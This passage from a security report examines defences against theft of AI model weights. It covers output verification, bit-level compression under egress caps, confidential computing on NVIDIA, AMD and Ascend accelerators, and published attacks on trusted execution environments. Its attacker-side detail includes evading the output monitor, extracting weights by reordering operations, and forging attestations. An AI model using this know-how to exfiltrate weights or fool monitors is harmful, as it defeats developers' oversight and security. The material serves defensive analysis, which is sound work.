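The most extreme method sends no text out of the boundary. A small model outside, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus, inside the boundary, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. A second copy of Haiku inside the boundary can generate the same questions, so only Opus's ten one-bit replies need to leave. At 500 million answers a day, that comes to 625 megabytes a day, and stealing half a terabyte at this rate would take more than two years.

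Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that Haiku got wrong and a larger Claude model got right. They report that it closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. As a control, they also let Haiku answer its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Solved after Haiku answered itself | Solved after Opus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
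| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the gain came from making Haiku check its own work. Opus's ten bits added nine points in geometry and much less elsewhere, and on two tests Haiku did better without them. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it could not in real use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped.

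A more basic limit is that the small model must ask the right questions. If it takes the wrong approach to a problem, it may ask only about steps that are correct, and Opus will confirm them all. Customers would therefore often get answers closer in quality to Haiku's than to Opus's. Rinberg and colleagues propose falling back on rewriting, and then on exact compression, when the questions don't work. But the developer would have to set the cap high enough for the traffic these fallbacks produce.

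### Larger models, agents and hostile prompts

None of the models in the verification experiments had more than about 32 billion weights, while leading models probably have trillions. Many of the largest are mixture-of-experts models, the kind on which the monitor missed the thief with the seed. The experiments also covered only ordinary text generation, so images and speech would need separate tests. When a model works as an agent and calls other programs, the log also has to include everything those programs returned, or the verifier cannot recompute what the model did next.

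Neither team tested speculative decoding, which typically makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Karvonen and colleagues expect recomputation to work with it, but each variant would need its own checking program and perhaps extra records from the server. A developer who turned off speculative decoding to make checking easier would lose that speedup.

The chat prompts came from ordinary users, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is still an open question how much a thief could gain by choosing prompts. When a prompt asks for random text, the seed still determines nearly every token, which limits the danger of such requests. The thief needs prompts that produce many near-ties, and can search for them in advance with a copy of a similar model.

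### What checking and compression cost

Computing is a small part of the cost of verification if the developer checks only a sample of answers. Compression takes more computing, because a machine outside the boundary has to run the small model token by token to unpack every answer. In effect, the developer runs a second inference service. Rewriting also requires the large model to write each answer twice.

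The verifier has to match the server in small details, such as the exact order in which it uses random numbers. Some serving programs don't draw a random number when only one token is left to choose from, and a verifier that does will use the wrong random numbers for later tokens. Changes to the model, the chips or the software can alter the honest error rate, so the developer has to measure it again on a server known to be clean.

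Compression depends even more on exact agreement. If the two copies of the small model compute slightly different probabilities, the rest of the answer can become nonsense. Rinberg and colleagues restart the encoding at intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they do not yet consider this robust enough.

Verification also requires a developer to keep customers' conversations, at least temporarily. If a tenth of tokens are output, a service that sends a terabyte of answers a day would log about ten terabytes a day, including prompts. Keeping these logs conflicts with any promise not to store conversations and gives thieves another target. A trusted logging device could choose the sample as soon as each answer is sent and delete the rest, but then staff could not review older answers after an alarm. To limit how much staff see, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious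 tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly and looking more closely only when a count passes a set limit.

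## Keeping decryption keys inside the chip, and the measured cost

Egress limits and inference verification restrict what an intruder on an inference server can send out, but the intruder can still read the weights. Hardware encryption is meant to prevent that. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator, so the server's operating system handles them but cannot decrypt them. If this works, the intruder has no readable weights to hide in the model's answers. Chip makers sell a version of it as confidential computing, which means running programs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor.

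### From the training site to the accelerator

The table below follows the accelerator requirements of Thiergart and colleagues. Much of the design already exists as a prototype. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) builds encryption, attestation and memory isolation into the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator. The intruder completely controls the host, which is the server's main processor and all its software.

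| Step | What happens | What the intruder on the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption at the source | The accelerators that trained the model encrypt the weights before exporting them | Encrypted files and their sizes |
| 2. Attestation | The chip signs a statement of its identity and the code it started with | The statement, which is not secret and which the intruder cannot forge |
| 3. Key release | The owner checks the statement and sends the weight key in a form that only this chip can read | An encrypted key |
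| 4. Isolation | The chip cuts off the host's access to part of its memory | Failed attempts to read that memory |
| 5. Decryption and computing | The chip decrypts the weights and the prompt and runs the model | How long the work takes and how much power it uses |
| 6. Exchange between accelerators | Hardware at each end encrypts everything on the link | Encrypted traffic, its volume and its timing |
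| 7. Return of the answer | The chip encrypts the answer, then gives the host access to it | An encrypted answer and its length |

Steps 2 and 3 have to be tied together, or an intruder could show the owner a genuine chip's statement and collect the key on another machine. A common solution is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The chip picks a secret number a and puts gᵃ in the statement it signs, where g is a public number and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The owner picks a secret number b and sends back gᵇ. Both can now compute gᵃᵇ, which they use to encrypt the weight key. The host relays both messages but cannot find gᵃᵇ without working out a or b.

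The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters, because devices in a server can normally read one another's memory directly. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator first removes the entries that let the host reach the model, the prompt and the working space, and then starts decrypting. The intruder can still switch the machine off or refuse to deliver messages, but this stops the service without exposing the weights. Dhar and colleagues exclude this kind of disruption from their threat model, along with side channels such as the timing and power use in step 5.

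Attestation describes the code the chip loaded, so a chip will still report approved code after an intruder has exploited a flaw in it. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation with logs that reveal tampering. This would catch changes to the code but might miss an exploit that leaves it unchanged. They also propose testing a sample of accelerators on delivery to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

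Ascend-CC removes the whole host from the trusted computing base, but the accelerator has its own operating system. One of its processors starts a minimal Linux kernel, which manages the connection to the host. This kernel should contain far fewer exploitable flaws than the full one that OpenAI's pipeline searched, but the host can send it messages that might exploit any that remain.

### Products on sale in 2026

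The draft standard criticizes NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators because their isolation depends on a TEE in the main processor and because commercial threat models exclude physical attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms the first point. Blackwell and the older Hopper generation need an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. The second criticism is too broad, because NVIDIA's threat model covers "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a device that records traffic between the processor and the accelerator, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones.

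In NVIDIA's system, the driver inside the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware agree on a key. They then exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. The encryption method, AES-256-GCM, gives each message a tag that only someone with the key can compute, so the accelerator rejects any message that an intruder has altered. Both ends also count messages, which lets the accelerator reject any that an intruder sends a second time.

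The weight key, however, goes into the confidential virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA describes a key broker, a service that holds the key until attestation succeeds and then releases it into protected memory. In the company's own tests, the virtual machine ran the Ubuntu operating system, a complete Linux kernel and the serving program SGLang. All of this software shares the protected area with the key, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the serving program, which has to process whatever customers send, is already inside that area.

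Confidential computing therefore offers only limited protection under full software compromise. It can protect the weights from a hostile host or cloud company, which helps a developer that rents machines. But it does not protect them from an intruder who can run code inside the virtual machine, which is also a general-purpose computer.

NVIDIA's newest generation covers more hardware but keeps the same basic arrangement. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms a single protected area of 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every data connection in the rack is encrypted. The earlier Blackwell generation protects groups of up to eight accelerators, and Hopper's multi-accelerator mode leaves the direct links between accelerators unencrypted. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential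 computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA's Dion Harris attributes the rack-wide TEE to the Vera main processor's confidential computing feature. The draft's first criticism therefore seems to apply to Vera Rubin as well, although NVIDIA now designs both the main processor and the accelerator. Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave, a cloud company, was offering the racks by October.

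AMD takes a similar approach in its MI455X accelerator and in Helios, a rack that holds 72 of them. The accelerator has a TEE, verifies its firmware using a root of trust built into the silicon, and can encrypt its links to other accelerators with AES-256-GCM. AMD describes a virtual machine whose protection extends across several accelerators, so the owner again has to trust the software inside it. Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least five of them, and the links between them carry the model's intermediate results and sometimes its weights. Link encryption is optional, so a buyer would need to make sure it is on. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Helios was in full production, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs*.

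In October 2026, NVIDIA added an option called Confidential Bare Metal for developers of leading models who use dedicated servers belonging to other companies (新浪网, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). The developer runs and checks the whole server, and the company that owns the building stays outside the trusted area. This suits a developer who distrusts that company. It appears to do much less against an intruder who already controls the developer's own software, because that software now runs the machine.

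Outsiders have had difficulty checking NVIDIA's protections. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the driver's kernel module was the only open-source component, so the researchers had to infer how some of the others worked. A later version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, presented at a machine learning systems conference in 2026, examined how the driver sends commands to the accelerator. It found that the commands were encrypted but that the records organising the queue, including memory addresses, were not. The host could find these records by scanning memory for an entry that contained its own address. This exposes no weights, but it could show an intruder more about what the accelerator is doing and when.

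### Approved operations in the wrong order

An accelerator that runs only signed programs can still leak the model's weights. Running a model takes many small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a result to the host. The host normally decides the order of these operations, so an intruder who controls the host can mount a composition attack, which changes the order without altering any program.

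Suppose one layer of a model has four weights, with 0.3 and −1.2 in the first row and 0.8 and 0.5 in the second. Multiplying the input (1, 0) by this layer gives (0.3, −1.2), which is the first row of weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second row. In a normal run, the result would pass through many more layers before anything left the chip. But an intruder who controls the order of operations can make the chip encrypt and return the result immediately after the multiplication. If the intruder is also posing as a customer, the chip encrypts the result with a key that the intruder has. Extracting a layer with 8,192 rows this way would take 8,192 requests.

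Ascend-CC checks the order of operations as well as the programs. The accelerator receives the complete list of operations for a model, compares the list and the programs with what the model's owner approved, and only then starts work. If the host has inserted an extra copy operation, the check fails. The accelerator's firmware does the checking, and a buyer cannot add this feature to a chip without the manufacturer's cooperation. Dhar and colleagues could add it partly because several of them worked for Huawei.

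The other remedy is to combine the operations into a few large programs, known as fused kernels, and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in any combination. Intermediate results then never reach a point where the host can redirect them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the advantage is that developers could do this without the chip maker, but the engineering would be more complicated. The verification would have to cover every input an intruder could supply, which would be easier for a few programs with fixed inputs and outputs than for hundreds of small ones.

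Both remedies suit serving better than research. A serving program repeats nearly the same operations for every token, so one approval lasts until the software changes. Researchers often run one operation and choose the next based on the result, so there is no complete list to approve in advance. The draft standard requires all code in the weight enclave to be tested and signed, so a researcher studying a model's inner workings would have to wait for each new program to be approved.

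### The measured slowdown

NVIDIA tested how confidential computing affects speed on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra accelerators. The server ran Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights stored at eight bits each, and each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows how much less text each accelerator produced per second with confidential computing on.

| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
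|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Performance falls by 3.9% on average, and only two of the 14 settings reach the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. Even so, a developer would need only about 4% more accelerators to make up the average loss, and about 8% more to make up the worst.

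Most of the slowdown comes from handing work to the accelerator. The processor has to do extra encryption each time, so sending many small pieces of work takes longer than sending a few large ones. Moving data to the accelerator is also slower. NVIDIA reduced both effects by changing the serving software, and a developer with its own software might have to make similar changes to get similar results.

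The comparison may slightly understate the performance loss from confidential computing. Both runs used a virtual machine, so the figures omit any loss from moving from a bare server to a virtual one. NVIDIA also left a memory option in SGLang switched off in the baseline. If that option speeds up normal serving but does not work with encryption, the real loss would be larger. The results cover only one model on one kind of server, and NVIDIA, which sells that server, ran the tests.

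Dhar and colleagues report much smaller losses for Ascend-CC, at 0.91% for a model with 125 million weights and 0.028% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. These figures exclude a one-time set-up. The loss is probably smaller on the larger model because it needs more computing but about the same amount of encryption. But both models fit on a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the results are weak evidence about models that need encrypted links between many chips.

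NVIDIA's benchmark did not include training runs, so its figures should not be applied to training. Inference sends prompts in and answers out, and both are small. In training, accelerators have to combine their updates at every step, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate would involve about 1.3 terabytes each time for DeepSeek-R1. The slowdown depends on whether the links can encrypt that much data at full speed. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin achieves nearly normal performance across a rack, but a large training run uses many racks, and the network between them needs encryption too. A developer planning to train inside such a system would have to measure the slowdown first.

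Confidential computing also makes it harder for engineers to speed up models. They rely on performance counters, which record in detail what the accelerator is doing. An intruder could use the same counters as a side channel, so NVIDIA disables them in its full confidential mode. A development mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so it is best suited to weights that nobody would want to steal.

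### Why the key needs separate protection

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so a person could copy it by hand. At the example cap of one terabyte a day, sending it out would take about three millionths of a second. Any cap that lets a service answer customers would also let the key out, and even a slow side channel is fast enough to leak it.

A thief can also steal an encrypted copy first, perhaps from a lost backup disk or a recorded transfer between sites, and get the key later, even years later. Changing the key after a suspected leak protects new copies, but the old key still decrypts the stolen one. Developers therefore have to guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as readable ones and count them against the egress limit.

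Properly encrypted data looks random, so a thief cannot compress it. At the full cap, taking the two-terabyte model in encrypted form takes two days, instead of the half day it would take with fourfold compression. This small benefit applies only if the thief has to take the copy before getting the key.

Using a different key for each backup, site and customer installation limits the damage from a leak, because each key decrypts only one copy. NVIDIA's keys for traffic between processor and accelerator limit it further. The system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets, so a leaked key exposes at most one session. Keys for stored weights cannot be destroyed this way, because someone has to be able to decrypt the weights later.

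The key broker is the most tempting target in the design because it can decrypt every copy of the weights whose key it holds, and it has to answer requests over a network. If it runs on an ordinary server, an intruder with full control of the server can release a key without attestation. The broker should hold its keys in dedicated hardware that makes the release decision itself, ideally requiring more than one person to approve unusual requests.

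Rules about which machines may receive a key must also be written in a form that such hardware can check. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. The standard is at an early stage, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

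### If the cryptography itself weakens

All of this assumes that the cryptography is sound. That became less certain on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used across the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the weaknesses probably affect the older systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics, chosen to resist quantum computers.

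Those older systems are mainly public-key methods, which pair a public key with a secret one. They let strangers agree on a shared key or check each other's signatures. The best known are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised organisations to assume that anything using either could be at risk. His advice is a precaution, and we can't tell from it what the models broke.

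Symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same secret key, provides most of the protection for weights but depends on public-key methods to establish that key.

| Part of the design | Kind of cryptography | Can an update replace it on a chip already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights, link traffic and answers | Symmetric, usually AES | No known need |
| Agreeing on session keys | Public-key | Probably, with new drivers and firmware |
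| Network connections to the key broker | Public-key | Yes, in ordinary software |
| Signing attestations | Public-key | Not the original identity key |
| Checking the maker's signature on firmware | Public-key | Usually not the first check, which is fixed in the chip |

A break in the key exchange would expose past as well as future traffic. An intruder who had recorded gᵃ, gᵇ and the encrypted weights could later work out the shared key and decrypt the weights. A developer can protect new sessions by changing the exchange, but can't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

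Forged attestations would be worse. If an intruder could calculate a chip's secret signing key from its public one, a program on any computer could impersonate the chip, and the key broker would send that program the weight key. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install firmware that turned off the chip's protections.

Neither of these is easy to repair on chips already in use. NVIDIA fuses the private signing key into each Blackwell accelerator during manufacture and never exposes it to software or firmware. This protects the key from intruders, but no update can rewrite it. New firmware could perhaps generate a second, post-quantum identity key, if the chip has somewhere safe to store it. Once attackers could forge the old key's signatures, those signatures would no longer prove that the new key was genuine, so staff would have to register each chip's new key in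 person, on machines they knew were not compromised. A developer with its own data centre could do that, but one renting chips from a cloud company would have to trust the cloud company to do it, which removes much of the reason for attestation.

The first firmware check is even harder to improve, because it runs before any firmware that could change it. If that check used a broken method, the developer would have to either stop anyone from installing firmware or replace the chips.

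Symmetric encryption looks safer, although AI systems are examining it too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two earlier results from Claude Mythos Preview. One was a new attack on AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, which does not affect the full version that protects weights. The other considerably weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, but the result is a reason to prefer chips whose signature schemes can be changed over chips with a single new scheme fixed in silicon.

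Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They can probably update their software by then, but accelerators with older identity keys may stay in service for years afterwards. A developer who keeps those accelerators will need another way to identify the chip requesting the weights.

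## Laboratory attacks on firmware, silicon and memory

Researchers have forged attestations on Intel and AMD server processors without breaking the cryptography, either by extracting the signing key or by getting the chip to sign a false statement. Their work is the best evidence on whether hardware enforcement removes vulnerabilities or only moves them to places that are harder to inspect and repair.

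Most of the published attacks target the TEEs in CPUs. These attacks matter for weights because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a CPU TEE, which usually holds the key that decrypts the weights. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, so a TEE has to encrypt whatever it stores there. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory cannot read the data but can recognise repeats. This is enough to expose a signing key, because a program computing a signature repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the key. An observer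 who can tell the entries apart can work out the key a few bits at a time.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. The machine passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign attestations for programs that ran with no protection. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD added to hide encrypted data from the host.

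Server TEEs also do not guarantee freshness, so the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, leaving old data in place that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, each attempt had a 50% chance of switching a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host read its memory. The researchers then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation looked normal throughout. A stronger TDX mode prevents this attack, but an attacker can still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

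The table compares the main attacks on memory.

| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment | What it exposed | Makers' answer | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | The memory module, or only software if the module's settings are unlocked | About $10 | Protected memory, open to tampering | AMD released new firmware | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Brief physical access and control of the host | Under €50 | Data in protected memory | Out of scope | No |
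| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Attestation and signing keys | Out of scope | No |
| DDRop (2026) | The same three, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit and control of the host | $159 in parts | Virtual machines' memory; forged attestations on TDX | Both makers received the findings in advance | Probably not |

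BadRAM is the exception in the last column. Every memory module carries a chip that reports the module's size to the server. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers made this chip report double the true size, which caused two addresses to refer to the same location. They could then change protected data through the second address. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes the remedy, a check for duplicate addresses at start-up. The attestation report records whether a machine has passed this check, so the owner of the weights can refuse to send them to a machine that has not.

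Less than a year after BadRAM was fixed, the same research team followed it with Battering RAM, which uses an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and redirects memory afterwards. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, the attack bypasses the BadRAM fixes and shows that the underlying hardware remains exposed. AMD responded in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that such attacks fall outside the product's published threat model and that it plans no mitigation. AMD gave the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel did so in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists processors up to the Xeon 6 generation as affected.

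Even if the makers changed their minds, they could do little for chips already in service. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. Intel also deliberately accepted weaker encryption in the server version of SGX so that it could protect a terabyte of memory. The earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes.

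The equipment for these attacks has become much cheaper. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched memory traffic with a set-up that Chuang and colleagues price at around $170,000. Six years later, Chuang and colleagues needed under $1,000, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The price hardly matters to an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion. The time spent at the machine and the chance of being noticed matter more, and both have also fallen. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap, which slowed the memory down, took up to 45 minutes to extract a key. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail. DDRop's board runs at full memory speed, and the attacker can do everything else remotely after one visit of a few minutes.

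None of these boards fits a leading AI accelerator, because the accelerator's memory is in the same package as the processor and has no socket. But an attacker may not need to touch the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues used their forged Intel attestation to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running the work outside any TEE. An owner who relied on that check would have released the weight key to an unprotected machine.

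### Attacks from the host's own software

The memory attacks require someone to be in the room. Another group of attacks requires no special equipment, only control of the host's software, which an attacker already has if the software is fully compromised.

The clearest case is EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers found in AMD processors. Microcode is the code inside a processor that determines how it carries out some of its instructions, and AMD signs each update so that nobody else can write one. The processor checks a short fingerprint of the update, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can write a different update with the same fingerprint. AMD computed fingerprints with the function CMAC, which does not prevent this if the attacker knows its key. Every processor has to contain that key to check an update, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that use it.

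The key was also public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google team's finding that an old Zen 1 chip used the example key published in a US government standard, and that AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161*, anyone with administrator rights on the host could therefore install their own microcode and undermine SEV-SNP.

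Three more recent attacks exploit the connections inside AMD's processors. One of them, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), targets Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between processor cores, memory and devices. A small security processor on the chip sets up SEV-SNP at start-up by writing a table of who may access each part of memory. The motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD explicitly does not trust, configures some of Infinity Fabric's routes. Schlüter and colleagues found that these settings affect writes to memory, contrary to the documentation. They used them to misdirect the security processor's writes, which left the table incomplete while SEV-SNP appeared to be working. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation.

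XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes a related attack that makes the same security processor perform privileged writes for the attacker. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that redirects the security processor's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though the memory protections were never set up. Even correct code on the security processor can fail if another component controls where its data goes.

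| Attack | What the attacker must control | What it exposed | AMD's answer | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign (2025) | Administrator rights on the host | Protected virtual machines; the processor's own microcode | New fingerprint function | Yes, with new motherboard firmware |
| StackWarp (2026) | The host | Encryption key, password checks and administrator rights inside a virtual machine | Microcode patches | Yes |
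| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Virtual machines' memory; forged attestations | Acknowledged the flaw | The researchers proposed two mitigations |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Virtual machines' memory; forged attestations | Security firmware in August, motherboard firmware planned for December | Yes, with both parts |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Virtual machines' data; decrypted microcode | Microcode in August, motherboard firmware planned for November | Yes |

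StackWarp lets a host alter a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its current working data. CISPA, the German research centre where Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues found it, says the attack never needs to read the decrypted data. The researchers nevertheless used it to recover an RSA key and log in without a password. AMD rated the flaw as low severity, but the researchers told SecurityWeek that a customer could no longer rely on the isolation between a virtual machine and its host. Severity ratings usually take into account the access an attacker needs as well as the damage, which may explain the difference. A developer who assumes the intruder already controls the host should give little weight to any reduction made for the access required.

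Skyfall exploits data left behind in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used values. It builds on earlier attacks of the same family and gets through gaps in AMD's fixes for them. It recovered data from protected virtual machines and also microcode in decrypted form, so attackers can now study some code that AMD distributes only encrypted.

All of these flaws are in AMD's products, but this is poor evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues first looked at Intel's equivalent check on the internal connections and gave up because it was proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and open-source reference code, which made the research feasible. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk also lists two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024, TDXdown and Heckler.

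### Accelerators and management controllers

Public research on accelerators is less developed. Some of it uses Rowhammer, in which rapidly accessing one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto produced the first such flips on an NVIDIA graphics processor, the A6000 workstation card. Flipping a single bit in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. This attack sabotages the model but doesn't reveal its weights. In 2026, the same group's GPUBreach attack flipped bits in the tables that separate one program's memory from another's, which let an unprivileged program read and write other programs' data.

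The Toronto attacks need no equipment, only the ability to run a chosen program on the card. NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which detects and repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, this slowed some AI work by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The Toronto group saw no flips on the A100, an older data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory. The danger to weights on leading accelerators is therefore unproven. A weight enclave that runs only approved programs would also block the hammering program.

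HyperTheft, which Unmitigated Risk lists under 2024, extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory, the same kind of leak that TEE.fail later exploited. The models were presumably far smaller than those leading developers now guard, but the attack shows that encrypted memory can leak model weights as well as keys.

Accelerators also run firmware with ordinary flaws. In February 2025, NVIDIA patched two such flaws in its eight-accelerator Hopper servers, and neither fix required new chips. One flaw let a customer with access to an accelerator put it into a faulty state. The other let someone who already controlled the server's management controller take over a second controller that manages the accelerators.

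The management controller is a small computer on the motherboard that lets staff restart or reinstall a server remotely, even while the main processor is off. It usually runs its own version of Linux and has its own network connection. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the management software in servers from several manufacturers, that let an attacker on the network skip the login. AMI issued a patch, but three months later the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one attackers were exploiting.

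That September another company, Binarly, showed that it could get malicious firmware past the signature check on some Supermicro controllers. One of its two methods bypassed a fix from earlier in the year. Supermicro released new firmware.

A management controller can often rewrite the main processor's start-up firmware, and Fabricked and Mior both need that access. An intruder could therefore combine a flaw in the controller with a flaw in the processor. For weight protection, the controller is another general-purpose computer on the motherboard.

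### What AI has found below the operating system

There is much less public evidence of AI finding flaws in firmware than in ordinary software. In 2025 Microsoft used its Security Copilot to help find 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system, and estimated that this saved about a week of work. Carlini and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones. Neither result is close in scale to the 948 Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's pipeline validated in a single run.

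Researchers have also used AI to test chip designs before manufacture. In 2024 Rostami and colleagues trained a language model to write test programs for RocketCore, an open processor design. Its programs exercised as much of the design in 52 minutes as an earlier tool's had in about 30 hours, and they uncovered two new bugs. The method compares a simulated chip with a reference model, so it suits a manufacturer better than an outsider who has only the finished chip.

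Part of the difference from ordinary software is that experiments are harder. AI tools can run thousands of copies of a program at once and learn immediately whether an exploit worked. Schlüter and colleagues had to write modified firmware to a motherboard and restart it. They had no proper hardware debugger, so they checked whether their code had run by reading two characters on the board's diagnostic display. One early attempt stopped the machine from starting.

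Much of their work, however, consisted of reading compiled firmware, tracing which modules changed certain settings and comparing the result with public code. AI models can already do a lot of this, and anyone can download motherboard firmware. AI will probably catch up with human researchers first on firmware, then on how components interact, and last on physical effects such as leaking signals. EntrySign would have been a good candidate for an AI reviewer because the mistake was a familiar misuse of a standard function with a published key.

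Faster analysis also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The computer maker ASUS mentioned the EntrySign fix on a public download page about two weeks before the planned disclosure. Google's researchers then held back the full details for another month so that customers could update. Attackers could use a model to compare the old and new firmware and work out some of those details before publication.

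### Have the vulnerabilities gone or moved?

People who favour hardware enforcement argue that its code is easier to check because it is smaller and rarely changes. Published attacks give this some support, since there are about a dozen TEE attacks here from two years, while one AI run found hundreds of kernel flaws. But far fewer people can look for flaws in chips, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.

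EntrySign shows that small code is an advantage only if someone competent reviews it. The error was in a short piece of code, and a cryptographer with access to it might have found the problem in an afternoon. But AMD's first Zen chips went on sale in 2017, and Google reported the flaw in September 2024. Because the code rarely changed, the error survived for seven years and affected every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

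Fabricked poses a harder problem for the argument for checking. A mathematical proof about the security processor's program would very likely have assumed that data written to memory arrives there, but this was false because the hardware did not behave as documented. A useful proof would also have to cover the hardware connections, which are proprietary.

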